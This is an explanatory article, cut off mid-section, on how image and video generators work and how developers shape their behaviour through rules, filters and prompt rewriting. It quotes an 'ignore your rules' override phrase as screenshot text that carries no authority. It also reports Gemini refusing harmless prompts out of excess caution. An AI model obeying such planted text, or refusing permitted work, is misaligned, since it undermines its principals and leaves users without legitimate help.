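# Intended behaviour in image and video generation models: rules, refusals, filters and how far chatbot alignment carries over

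## How image and video generators work, and where their behaviour can be shaped

An image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Video generators turn prompts into video, some with sound, and many models of both kinds can also alter a photograph the user supplies. These systems are in everyday use. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with that company's products, including ChatGPT. Developers therefore have to decide what these systems should draw, decline or change, and then get the systems to comply.

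Much of the work of shaping behaviour happens outside the generator. In ChatGPT, the user writes to a chat model, a language model that calls the generator when the user wants a picture. Other models check the request before generation and the picture afterwards. This section starts with the generator because its limits explain why most of these other parts are needed.

### From static to picture

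Many generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers collect captioned pictures, add random noise to each, and have a neural network estimate the noise. The amount of noise ranges from a light grain to something close to pure static. Training shrinks the gap between the estimate and the true noise. Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator, was trained on more than 2.3 billion captioned pictures, according to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023).

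To make a new picture, the program starts from static, uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts a little of it, and repeats. It works in many small steps because removing all the noise at once would be extremely hard. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as refinement from coarse to fine, with rough structure first and detail later. Different starting static leads to a different picture, so one prompt can yield any number of pictures.

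The prompt enters as a second input. A text encoder turns the words into numbers, and the network uses them when it estimates the noise. On its own this gives the prompt a rather weak hold on the result, so most systems strengthen it with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the developers delete the caption from a random share of the examples. The network thereby learns to estimate noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the program asks for both estimates and combines them:

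guided estimate = estimate without the prompt + weight × (estimate with the prompt − estimate without the prompt)

In symbols:

ε̃ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

Here z is the noisy picture at the current step, c is the prompt in numerical form, ε is the network's noise estimate, and s is the weight, usually known as the guidance scale. The bracket isolates the difference that the prompt makes. Suppose that at some point in the picture the estimate is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.25 with it. A weight of 1 gives 0.25, the ordinary estimate with the prompt. A weight of 8 gives 0.20 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.60, which exaggerates whatever the prompt contributed. A weight of 0 ignores the prompt altogether. Schramowski and colleagues put the usual range at anything up to 20. (Ho and Salimans write the same sum as (1 + w) times the estimate with the prompt minus w times the estimate without it; setting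 s = 1 + w makes the two agree.)

Ho and Salimans found that a higher guidance weight makes individual pictures better but the set of pictures less varied. In a toy example with three classes of data, stronger guidance squeezed each class into a smaller region, further from the other classes. With a higher weight, a prompt for a doctor would plausibly produce more pictures resembling the most doctor-like examples in the training data, though their experiments did not test that.

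The formula also lets developers change what the generator produces without retraining anything. They can add terms to the sum, such as one that pushes the picture away from nudity.

Video diffusion works on the same principle but has more data to denoise. The first version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, started from a clip that looked like static and removed the noise over many steps, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards.) Sora first compressed video into a smaller numerical form and cut that into patches, each covering a small area over a short stretch of time. It processed many frames together so that a person who walked behind a tree looked the same when they reappeared. Its successor added a synchronised soundtrack, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, so OpenAI also runs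 transcripts of the audio through its safety models, along with the prompts and frames.

### Generators inside chat models

An autoregressive generator produces a picture piece by piece instead of starting from static. Each piece is conditioned on the pieces before it, much as a language model produces a sentence. OpenAI moved to this method in March 2025 with 4o image generation. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts it with the earlier DALL·E models, which used diffusion, and describes the new generator as natively embedded within ChatGPT. The generator could therefore use the chat model's knowledge. It could also produce long stretches of correct text, follow detailed instructions, and start from photographs users uploaded.

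The guidance formula does not apply in the form above because there is no noise to estimate. Although the same model can now generate both text and images, OpenAI kept image-making as a separate step that the chat model triggers, with checks before and after. OpenAI describes those checks in detail in the system cards for its 2026 image models, but does not state which kind of generator the models use.

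### One request, stage by stage

When a user types "a doctor at work" into ChatGPT, the chat model handles the request first. It has more options than any other component: it can call the generator, reply in words, ask what kind of doctor the user has in mind, or refuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a stack in which a language model also compares the request with OpenAI's policy before anything goes to the generator. Nothing in this request calls for a refusal, so it moves on to the next stage.

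The user's request may be reworded before it reaches the generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that in ChatGPT, the chat model wrote the prompt that the generator received, and added detail where the request was vague. A four-word request might become a description of a woman of fifty in a white coat, examining a child's ear in a bright clinic, in the style of a press photograph. This is called prompt rewriting, and it can also remove details, such as a celebrity's name. By 2026 the preparation could be more elaborate. The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can search the web and reason about the picture before drawing it.

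The input filter comes next. For Images 2.5, this is a model trained to reason about policy, and it checks all text and images before they reach the generator. The request for a picture of a doctor passes. If the user had attached a photograph of her own doctor and asked for him to be "at work" in a brothel, the filter would need to consider the photograph and the words together, since each might be acceptable alone.

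Then the generator runs. The developer has already made most of the relevant choices, including which pictures to leave out of the training data, what further training to apply, and how much weight to give the prompt. In *Moderation in Real Time*, an account of the safeguards at the video company Runway, McDowell (2026) calls the model itself the first layer of defence.

The output filter inspects the finished picture and can withhold it. Even a harmless prompt can produce an unsuitable picture. An early version of DALL·E 3, for example, occasionally produced suggestive pictures from a prompt about someone enjoying a picnic in the park. A filter can normally only block a picture, while the chat model, the prompt rewriting and the generator can all change it. OpenAI built a partial exception for DALL·E 3 in 2023. When the output filter detected a racy image, the system ran the prompt again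 and steered the denoising away from whatever had triggered the filter.

If the picture passes, the user gets it with marks of its origin. Images 2.5 attaches metadata in an industry format, C2PA, and an invisible watermark, SynthID. After that, the developer can act mainly on the user's account, which it can suspend for repeated misuse.

Runway uses the same basic sequence of input check, generation and output check. With live video, it can't check the full output before showing it, because the user watches the first frames before the last ones exist. Runway instead checks frames during the stream, halts the stream if one fails, and checks the whole clip again before the user can download or share it. It does this last check because, as McDowell notes, a frame can look fine alone and still be a problem in the context of the full video.

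All of these stages except the generator belong to the product, and anyone who runs an openly released generator can leave them out. Stable Diffusion, for example, came with an output filter for explicit images. Schramowski and colleagues entered prompts they knew would trigger this filter into lexica.art, a public website that used the model, and the site produced the images, apparently without restriction.

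### How a generator differs from a chatbot

A chatbot can decline a bad request and explain why, or ask a question if the request is unclear. A plain diffusion generator has no natural way to do either, because it turns every prompt into a picture. It can even generate a picture without a prompt, which is what the term ε(z) in the guidance formula represents. Developers can train it to respond to a forbidden prompt with a different or spoiled picture, but the user then gets an odd image with no explanation. Systems therefore rely on the chat model to refuse requests and the filters to block them.

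This limit is becoming slightly less strict because recent generators can write legible text. When OpenAI tested Images 2.5 for dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, it had the model write its reasoning and final answer inside a picture. Such a model could presumably draw a written refusal, though it is simpler to have a chat model write one.

If no component returns an explanation, the user may receive nothing. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four generators with descriptions of scenes that left out attributes such as race, religion or sex. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the requests. When an image is missing without explanation, the user can't tell whether the cause was a rule, an overcautious filter or a technical fault.

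Image generators also have to make up more detail than chatbots do. A chatbot can write a paragraph about a doctor without mentioning the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, but a picture of the doctor's face has to show something for each. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, argue that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information. "A man counting money in a car" leaves open the currency and which side the steering wheel is on. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies some kind of cutting tool. Hardly any prompt mentions that the people in it are wearing clothes. The system has to fill in all these details, and unless the developer considers the defaults, they will be whatever was common in the training data.

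OpenAI measured some of these defaults in 2025, using open-ended prompts for single people such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". DALL·E 3 drew men 86% of the time and 4o image generation 79%. The share of people whom OpenAI's evaluation classed as white fell from 90% with DALL·E 3 to 67% with 4o. OpenAI said the figures do not imply a single correct balance, which seems right, since the share of doctors who are women differs between countries. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that generators could avoid choosing one answer by drawing an ambiguous picture or offering a varied set.

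Users who dislike a default can ask for something else, which mostly works with a chatbot but is less reliable with an image generator. Dai and colleagues wrote each of 1,831 scenes in three versions: one that didn't specify the attribute being tested, one that asked for the stereotype and one that asked for its opposite. When the attribute wasn't specified, Qwen-Image, a Chinese generator, drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and the opposite in 5%. Those shares are a poor guide to prompts in general, because the researchers kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype. Where the default was strongest, asking for the stereotype worked 97% of the time and asking for the opposite worked 54% of the time. In 31% of pictures for the opposite request, the model drew the stereotype anyway. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every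 sample.

Following prompts more closely does not remove a generator's defaults either. Of the four generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was best at matching prompts that left details unspecified, doing so in 99.6% of its pictures, but its pictures also had the highest average stereotyping score.

Finally, copying an image leaves behind any caveat in its caption by default. A chatbot can put a warning that a story is invented in the same text as the story, so people have to remove it deliberately. OpenAI's first Sora system card gives the example of a protest scene, which may be legitimate creative work but becomes disinformation when someone posts it as news. No filter can settle this when the clip is generated, because the harm depends on words that somebody adds later. Metadata and watermarks partly substitute for the caveat. A visible watermark is the most direct substitute, but artists who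 tested Sora found that it got in the way of their work, and OpenAI let paying users download clips without it. The company concedes that "there is no single solution to provenance".

### Intended behaviour and three ways to miss it

Whether a picture is a mistake depends on the system's intended behaviour, meaning what the developer says it should do. OpenAI's main statement of intended behaviour is its Model Spec, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes as "a document which defines how we want our AI models to behave". OpenAI has also described it as an attempt to make intended behaviour explicit to the public as well as inside the training process. A system can do exactly what its developer intended and still do something bad, so it helps to distinguish three failures.

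The rewriting rule can be wrong even when every component works as designed. If a developer tells the rewriting model to vary the race and sex of the people in every prompt, the results will be good for "a doctor at work" but absurd for "the founding fathers". OpenAI tests for this by checking whether prompts with a known historical answer produce that answer. DALL·E 3 did so 92% of the time and 4o image generation 97%.

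Developers may have no rule for some choices, such as whether users in Nairobi and Oslo who ask for a picture of a doctor should get similar-looking doctors. In 2025 OpenAI described pictures that suit the user's location as an eventual goal, which suggests that no rule yet covered the question.

A system can also fail to follow a sound rule. In trials, the early DALL·E 3 produced nudity that OpenAI's content policy prohibited, in a few cases where the setting was medical.

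A wrong rule needs rewriting, a missing rule needs writing, and a system that disobeys a good rule needs engineering work. An outsider usually cannot tell from one picture which of these fixes is needed. One picture of a male doctor is compatible with almost any rule, but twenty in a row conflict with OpenAI's stated aim that the model reflect "a relevant range of possibilities" when the prompt leaves a detail open. OpenAI ran each of its open-ended prompts twenty times. With 4o image generation, only 46% of the prompts for single people produced more than one gender across the twenty pictures, up from 35% with DALL·E 3. For the other 54%, every picture showed the same gender. By the company's own aim, that is a failure to follow the rule, and one that can be seen only by running the same prompt many times.

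## What developers' published rules say

A developer that publishes its rules gives outsiders a standard for judging the images its models produce. The Verge pointed out in *OpenAI's Model Spec outlines some basic rules for AI* (May 2024) that without such a standard, it is often hard to tell a bug from a badly built model. Its example was Google's Gemini image generator, which had drawn "diverse Nazis". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing its Model Spec, arguing that a public target lets people tell faults from intended behaviour and gives them something specific to criticise.

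### Rules for users and rules for models

In a usage policy, a company tells people what they may not do with its products. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to generate or distribute content that relates to child sexual abuse or facilitates violent extremism or non-consensual intimate imagery, among other things. Because the policy also covers distribution, a user can break it by sharing a picture even if there was no reason to refuse to generate it. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to its help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

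OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* similarly forbids people who use its image tools to defraud, scam or mislead others with the results, and treats hiding the use of AI as a breach. A chat model can't enforce that rule by itself, because the deception may be in a caption the user adds later.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) consists mostly of instructions to the model. The 27 October 2025 edition lists image generation among the tools the chat model can call, alongside fetching web pages. For images, the Spec therefore covers when the chat model should call the generator, what it should ask for and what it should tell the user. The Spec can affect a separate generator only through the prompt, or through training and filters that OpenAI designs to match it. OpenAI says explicitly that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product.

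It was less clear at first whether the Spec applied to images. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gave its scope as ChatGPT and the API (through which other companies use OpenAI's models). ChatGPT already included DALL·E 3, but the announcement's examples were all written exchanges. By October 2025, the Spec's rule on erotica and gore explicitly covered "visual content".

The chat model could follow the Spec in drawing a campaign poster, and the user could still break OpenAI's usage policies by putting it up. Under the Spec, the model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech addresses a broad audience, and a poster for the general public seems no different. The model may not produce an advertisement that plays on the fears of one generation of voters. The usage policies, however, forbid users to engage in political campaigning at all.

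Developers also publish promises about their own conduct. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to removing abuse material from its training data and reporting confirmed cases to the authorities. It also commits the company to addressing the risk that a model trained on both ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content may combine the two. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* goes further and says the company screens its training data to keep out all sexual content, whether it involves adults or minors. Promises about training data matter most for openly released generators, because users can remove the filters but can't easily undo the choice of training data.

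### The Model Spec applied to pictures

Every rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule. Only OpenAI can vary a "system" rule, such as by product or the user's age. Below these are rules that outside developers can change, rules that users can change by asking, and guidelines that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a pirate's voice implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

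The strictest rule concerns sexual content involving minors, the only category that OpenAI calls "prohibited". This means that the model must never produce it, even when the user supplies the material and only wants it altered. The rule allows non-graphic discussion in settings such as sex education.

Under an OpenAI system rule, the model should not produce erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual acts, or extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts. The artistic exception is broad for an image generator, since a user could describe almost any picture as art. The rule also doesn't define how graphic gore must be to count as "extreme". OpenAI's worked example is a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, where the approved reply keeps the tension and leaves out the explicit detail. A generator could draw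 the same couple embracing in the carriage, but the example doesn't help decide how much skin and contact the picture may show.

OpenAI came close to relaxing this rule. In the October 2025 Spec, it said it was exploring how to let people generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings, while still ruling out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The same month, it announced a plan to allow erotica for adults in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in reply to critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). In March 2026, after two delays, the company shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026)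 gives two of the reasons, which are that investors became alarmed after xAI's chatbot Grok generated child sexual abuse material, and that ChatGPT misjudged users' ages more than 10% of the time. Any rule that depends on age can be no more reliable than the age check behind it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the Spec updates of December 2025 and August 2026 list no change to the rule on erotica.

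A root rule in the Spec forbids content that demeans protected groups but allows depictions of hateful material for critical or educational purposes, an exception that is harder to apply to pictures. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks to see propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and to learn why it is harmful. The approved reply quotes a line from an antisemitic leaflet of the 1930s, labels it as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it. The failing reply quotes the same line and adds only that it was a common slogan at the time. Whether the quotation is acceptable therefore depends on the text around it. If the user had asked for a propaganda poster, that text would be in the chat and not in the picture. The rule doesn't require the picture itself to include the framing, though OpenAI could ask for this, perhaps by having the generator draw the poster as an exhibit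 in a museum case.

The Spec's rule on altering a user's own material also fits text better than photographs. The model may translate, summarise or reformat sensitive material that the user provides, as long as it adds nothing disallowed. OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk because the user already has the material and could alter it with many other tools. That reasoning holds for cropping a bloody war photograph or correcting its colours, but it fails for most of what people want from an image editor, because an edit usually adds something to the picture. Adding wounds to a photograph of an unhurt man creates new gore, and undressing a person in a photograph creates new sexual content. Under the Spec, the model should also assume that users have the right to share what they upload. This assumption is reasonable for a user's own essay but much riskier for a photograph of somebody else.

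Two smaller provisions carry over more easily. OpenAI tells the model to treat disguised content, such as text written backwards or in code, as if the user had asked for it openly. A picture of a page of bomb-making instructions would presumably count as disguised content. Words inside an uploaded image have no authority by default, so if a screenshot contains the sentence "ignore your rules", the model should treat it as information about the screenshot.

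A general guideline for creative work encourages the model to take some risks and not always choose the safest or most predictable option. Every rule described above overrides this guideline, so calling a request creative doesn't permit anything those rules prohibit, except where a rule has its own exception for art.

### From blanket refusals to real-world harm

*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) gives the clearest explanation of OpenAI's more permissive rules for pictures. Joanne Jang, then the company's head of model behaviour, wrote the post in March 2025, the week OpenAI launched 4o image generation. She described a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

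She argued, partly from humility, that staff at an AI company should not decide what other people may create, and that after each launch they discover good uses they had not imagined. She also thought that developers weigh harms and benefits unfairly. Her team would catch itself asking whether people really needed better memes when somebody could use them to hurt others. That question treats small, everyday pleasures as needing justification against a hypothetical worst case. The loss from refusing is also hard to see, because nobody can point to pictures and ideas that were never made.

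The cases she chose show what the change meant in practice:

- **Altering someone's features.** The model had been refusing requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". Jang objected that these refusals implied, without anyone intending it, that being Asian or heavy was offensive.
- **Swastikas.** OpenAI decided against a complete ban because the symbol has real educational and cultural uses. It was still working on technical methods to identify and refuse harmful ones.
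- **Minors.** Here the company "decided to play it safe", with stronger protections for people under 18.

For public figures, OpenAI replaced judgements about who was important enough to protect with a list that people could join to opt out.

Jang anticipated the objection that OpenAI was simply "lowering its safety standards", and replied that this didn't do justice to the team's research, debates and care for users and society. She repeated a colleague's remark that ships are safest in the harbour but that isn't what ships are for. She also credited better technical controls, which let the company allow more without allowing everything.

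The reply's appeal to the team's care is weaker than its argument from precision, since careful people can still set a standard too low. If a rule blocks requests to make someone look heavier without preventing any harm, dropping it does not reduce safety. Whether standards fell depends on whether one measures refusals or harm. OpenAI certainly refused less, and Jang called the new policies more permissive, but her post gives no figures on whether more harm resulted.

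Some of her examples also support her better than others. The case for dropping the refusals about features is strong, although a bully could send the same request about a classmate. The swastika case is weaker, because OpenAI relaxed the ban while it was still developing the methods meant to catch misuse. A policy based on real-world harm requires some knowledge of what will happen to the picture, and OpenAI admits in its 2026 account of the Spec that the model rarely has information about the user's full situation, intent or later use of the output. The one real advantage of a blanket ban is that it doesn't require this knowledge. This may be why OpenAI kept the broad approach for minors, where a single mistake can do severe damage.

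### OpenAI and Google compared

Google's rules are shorter and more categorical. Google rewrote them in December 2024, and its *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the rewrite as a simplification that added no new prohibitions. The rewrite made some existing prohibitions explicit, including the ban on creating non-consensual intimate imagery. The policy allows exceptions (Search Engine Journal, *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*), including for educational, documentary and artistic purposes (Swipe Insight, *Google Updates Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy with Clearer Guidelines*, 2024). Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to other businesses, applies the same policy to image generation and also describes the safeguards.

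| | OpenAI's Model Spec, 27 October 2025 | Google's policy, 17 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | No erotica, except in contexts such as science, news or art | No sexually explicit content and no non-consensual intimate imagery; some exceptions |
| Graphic violence | No extreme gore, with the same exceptions as for erotica | Nothing that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism; Google Cloud's safeguards also aim to stop "violent" images |
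| Hate symbols | Fall under the rule on hateful content, which allows critical and educational depictions | Fall under the ban on hate speech; some exceptions |
| Political content | Persuasion for a broad audience allowed; persuasion aimed at a person or demographic group forbidden | Deceptive content forbidden |
| Minors | No sexual content involving minors in any context | Nothing that relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation |
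| Whom it addresses | The model, and people who want to judge the model | The user |
| Reasons given | Commentary beside many of the rules | A general aim of responsible, legal and safe use |
| Can outsiders test it? | Partly, with published examples and test prompts | Hardly, because it sets no standard for the model's replies |

The entries on minors concern children who appear in pictures, so children who ask for pictures need separate rules. OpenAI bars children under 13 from its products. When it launched 4o image generation, it also tried to stop users it believed to be under 18 from creating some kinds of age-inappropriate pictures. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) then introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, including that the model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with them.

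A policy's wording is a poor guide to how strict a product feels. Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright*, a help page from a platform that offers image models from several companies, rates Google's Gemini and Imagen as the most restrictive it carries and describes them as strict on graphic content. This is one vendor's impression, and the page gives no counts to support it. Still, the rating would be hard to predict from Google's policy, which has exceptions for education and art, so the strictness presumably comes from something else, such as the model's training or the filter settings.

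### A battlefield scene under three sets of rules

A history teacher might ask for a realistic picture of the first day of the Battle of the Somme, with dead and wounded soldiers in front of the trenches, for a class of fourteen-year-olds.

Under the Model Spec, the chat model first has to judge whether the picture would count as extreme gore. Bodies lying in mud probably wouldn't. Open wounds and severed limbs might, but the historical exception could then apply, and the teacher has stated her purpose. If she hadn't, the model would have to infer the context from the mention of a real battle. OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous and, in the neighbouring rule on illicit behaviour, never to question users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In that spirit, the model should draw the scene. It might reasonably ask how graphic the picture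 should be, since that helps the teacher get what she wants without questioning her motives.

If one of her pupils sends the same request, the historical exception still applies, but so do the limits for users under 18. OpenAI's published wording refers to "potentially age-inappropriate content" and doesn't specify whether that includes a dead soldier in a school project. The teacher and the pupil might therefore get different pictures for the same request.

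Google's policy is unlikely to prohibit the teacher's picture, which doesn't facilitate terrorism or promote hatred, and the educational exception would support her if anyone objected. But she could comply with every rule and still get no picture. Google Cloud describes its safeguards as designed to prevent violent material, and warns that the model may refuse an unsafe prompt or that the system may block the prompt or the result. A filter that reacts to blood has no obvious way to take into account that the picture is for a lesson.

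Under its rules for the Sora feed, where users shared generated videos until the company closed the app in March 2026, OpenAI removed realistic graphic violence to keep the feed suitable for a broad audience. It would probably have removed a video of the Somme scene, even one made for a good purpose. But the rule applied to the feed, so it gave no reason to stop the teacher from making the video and showing it in class. Chatbot developers seldom need to distinguish between making and sharing, because only the user sees a chat unless somebody shares it. For images and video, the distinction lets a developer allow more in what people make than in what it shows to everyone.

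If the scene is instead a Nazi rally in 1936, the hate-symbol rules decide what is allowed. The Spec's educational exception covers swastikas on the banners, as long as the picture doesn't endorse them. But an accurate picture of a rally, with flags, torches and an adoring crowd, looks very much like the propaganda the Nazis made of their rallies, so it would be just as useful to a neo-Nazi even if the request is entirely educational.

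### Checking compliance from outside

In February 2025, OpenAI put the Spec in the public domain and released the prompts it had used to test its models' compliance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a larger suite of tests, meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply more often than its older ones, though it attributes a small part of the gain to judging old models by recent rules.

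An outsider would find it hard to test pictures in the same way. The Spec's examples on erotica, hate, extremism and political persuasion all consist of written replies, so the tester would have to decide alone what a compliant picture looks like. OpenAI also notes that the public text may omit details of its policy. If the teacher's Somme picture never arrived, the tester would need to know which component had stopped it, because a wrongful refusal by the chat model would breach the Spec but a wrongful block by a separate filter would fall outside it. Even a clear breach might be temporary, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do.

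When a developer publishes less, even an ordinary customer can't tell what behaviour is intended. In *Gallery depicts babies and children*, a January 2026 post on Adobe's user forum, a customer with a commercial account asked why Adobe's software kept declining a request for a picture of a baby in a car safety seat when Adobe's own gallery showed pictures of babies (swest@wboc, 2026). The only explanation the software gave was "prompt declined". A volunteer replied that still images of children should be allowed and that the prohibition applied to video, but wasn't sure how the restriction worked.

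## Rewriting the user's prompt

Developers introduced prompt rewriting to get better pictures. A language model rewords the user's request before the generator receives it. OpenAI soon used rewriting to enforce rules as well.

### Why generators need long prompts

The need for long prompts comes from the captions that generators learn from. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the DALL·E 3 technical paper by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes internet captions as short, incomplete and often wrong. People who caption a photograph of a kitchen rarely mention the sink, for example, and one picture of a white bathtub had the caption "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk".

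The researchers therefore trained a model to write new captions, including long ones that cover the background, colours and any visible text. Its caption for the bathtub image mentioned the pendant lights and a potted plant. They then trained image generators that differed only in the kind of caption used. Generators trained on synthetic captions matched prompts slightly better when the prompts were ordinary human captions, and much better when they were long captions. OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 on a mixture of 95% synthetic captions and 5% human ones.

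This created a problem, because generators do badly with prompts unlike those in their training data, and most people type short prompts. The researchers therefore had GPT-4, then OpenAI's main language model, expand each prompt to between 15 and 80 words. "A bird scaring a scarecrow" became a description of a large bird swooping over a sunlit field towards a trembling scarecrow in tattered clothes.

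Expanding prompts improved results on DrawBench, a set of deliberately awkward prompts. DALL·E 3 drew the right thing 70.4% of the time from the short prompts and 81.0% from the expanded ones, even though the judge, itself a model, compared every picture with the original short prompt. DALL·E 2 gained only 3.4 points and Stable Diffusion XL 4.2, which fits the idea that generators trained on long captions benefit most from expanded prompts. The judge did no better than chance on some tasks, such as counting objects, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

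Video generators use the same method. OpenAI trained the first Sora on detailed captions and had a language model rewrite users' prompts. The rewriter for Google's video model Veo can add camera movements and sound effects, according to Google's *Turn the prompt rewriter off*.

### How rewriting came to enforce rules

When a language model writes every prompt, a developer can change what the generator draws by editing the language model's instructions, which takes far fewer resources than retraining the generator. OpenAI did this with DALL·E 3 in October 2023. Besides adding detail, ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, described branded objects generically and specified the attributes of people the user had described only vaguely.

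In one of OpenAI's examples, a prompt described Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a beach in Hawaii. The rewritten version kept the beach, the floral shirt and the ukulele but called him "a political leader". In another, LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby became "a professional basketball player". An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures whom the prompt didn't name, so OpenAI added other safeguards.

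OpenAI added the rule about vague descriptions of people in response to an early trial in which the people in generated pictures tended to be white, young and female. It tuned ChatGPT's instructions so that a prompt such as "A portrait of a veterinarian" would produce descriptions of different kinds of people.

The fullest source for these instructions is a leaked text in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. OpenAI has not confirmed it, but ChatGPT gave the same text to different user accounts, so the model probably didn't invent it. According to this text, ChatGPT had to state each person's descent and gender, and people in a given occupation should not all be of the same gender or race. It had to replace "president" with "politician" and "Pope" with "religious figure", so that a title wouldn't reveal who was meant. The rule on names also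 covered misspellings such as "Barake Obema".

The leaked rules also contradicted one another. One barred ChatGPT from creating images of politicians and required it to recommend other ideas. Another required it to "silently modify" any description that named a specific person. A user who asked for a picture of a president could therefore have received either a refusal with other suggestions or an image made from a silently altered description, depending on which rule the model followed.

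### DALL·E 3's test of rewriting set-ups

OpenAI tested how well different set-ups followed its guidelines for rewriting prompts. It compared untuned and tuned instructions for ChatGPT, each with and without a second language model that rewrote the prompt again. The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's ideal behaviour, and are meaningful only relative to one another.

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewriter | GPT-4 as second rewriter | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second rewriter |
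|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

Better instructions alone added only 3.2 points, while a second rewriter added at least 10 with either set of instructions. The best result came from GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further for this task. But OpenAI first deployed the version that scored 64.0, citing latency (a second rewriter adds a wait before every picture), performance and user experience. Part of the gap between DALL·E 3's intended and actual behaviour therefore came from a product decision, since OpenAI had already built a version that followed its guidelines more closely.

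OpenAI gives an example of how rewriting could go wrong, in which the subject is a kingdom of "tiny potato kings", or potatoes with crowns. One version of the prompt put them on thrones above potato farms and villages, with no humans. Another placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. The rewriter had applied a rule about describing people to a scene that contained none, so it added some. OpenAI called this over-grounding and reported particular difficulty with it in early versions. The leaked instructions include the sentence "Adjust only human descriptions", which may have been an attempt to prevent it.

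A rewriter can control which words it adds to a prompt, but even a correct addition can change other parts of the image. When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the man's ethnicity changed, and so did the blurred background. In another test, a prompt described a guitarist as Asian but didn't specify the ethnicity of the violinist beside him, and the violinist became Asian too. When the prompt called the guitarist African, the violinist did not change in the same way.

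### The Gemini case of February 2024

Google had a much more public failure. In early February 2024, it let its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people using the Imagen 2 generator. Users who asked for people from history got plainly wrong pictures, including the racially diverse Nazis that The Verge later cited. Gemini also refused some ordinary requests. Google paused the generation of people within three weeks.

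Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. It also wanted the feature to work for users worldwide, who might expect a range of people when they asked for football players or someone walking a dog.

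Raghavan said that two things had gone wrong. The tuning meant to vary the people in pictures did not account for requests where variety was plainly wrong, which led to the historically false images. The model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan said that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that, as should a request for people in a particular historical setting. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but did not promise that Gemini would never embarrass Google again.

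Raghavan confirmed that tuning caused the false historical pictures but didn't say whether Google had tuned the generator, the chat model or the instructions to a rewriter. Many observers assumed that a hidden instruction had inserted racial terms into users' prompts. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly attribute users' reports of such pictures to "diversity interventions", meaning additions to the prompt that ask for varied people. This guess is reasonable, since OpenAI had publicly described a similar method four months earlier. But Wan and colleagues couldn't test Gemini because Google had already turned the feature off.

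### Variety and historical accuracy

They could test whether such additions cause this kind of error in other generators. They compiled 756 records of groups in historical events and took the race or gender of the people involved from Wikipedia. They then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group, with and without an added instruction such as "from diverse gender / racial groups". A classifier labelled the faces in the pictures.

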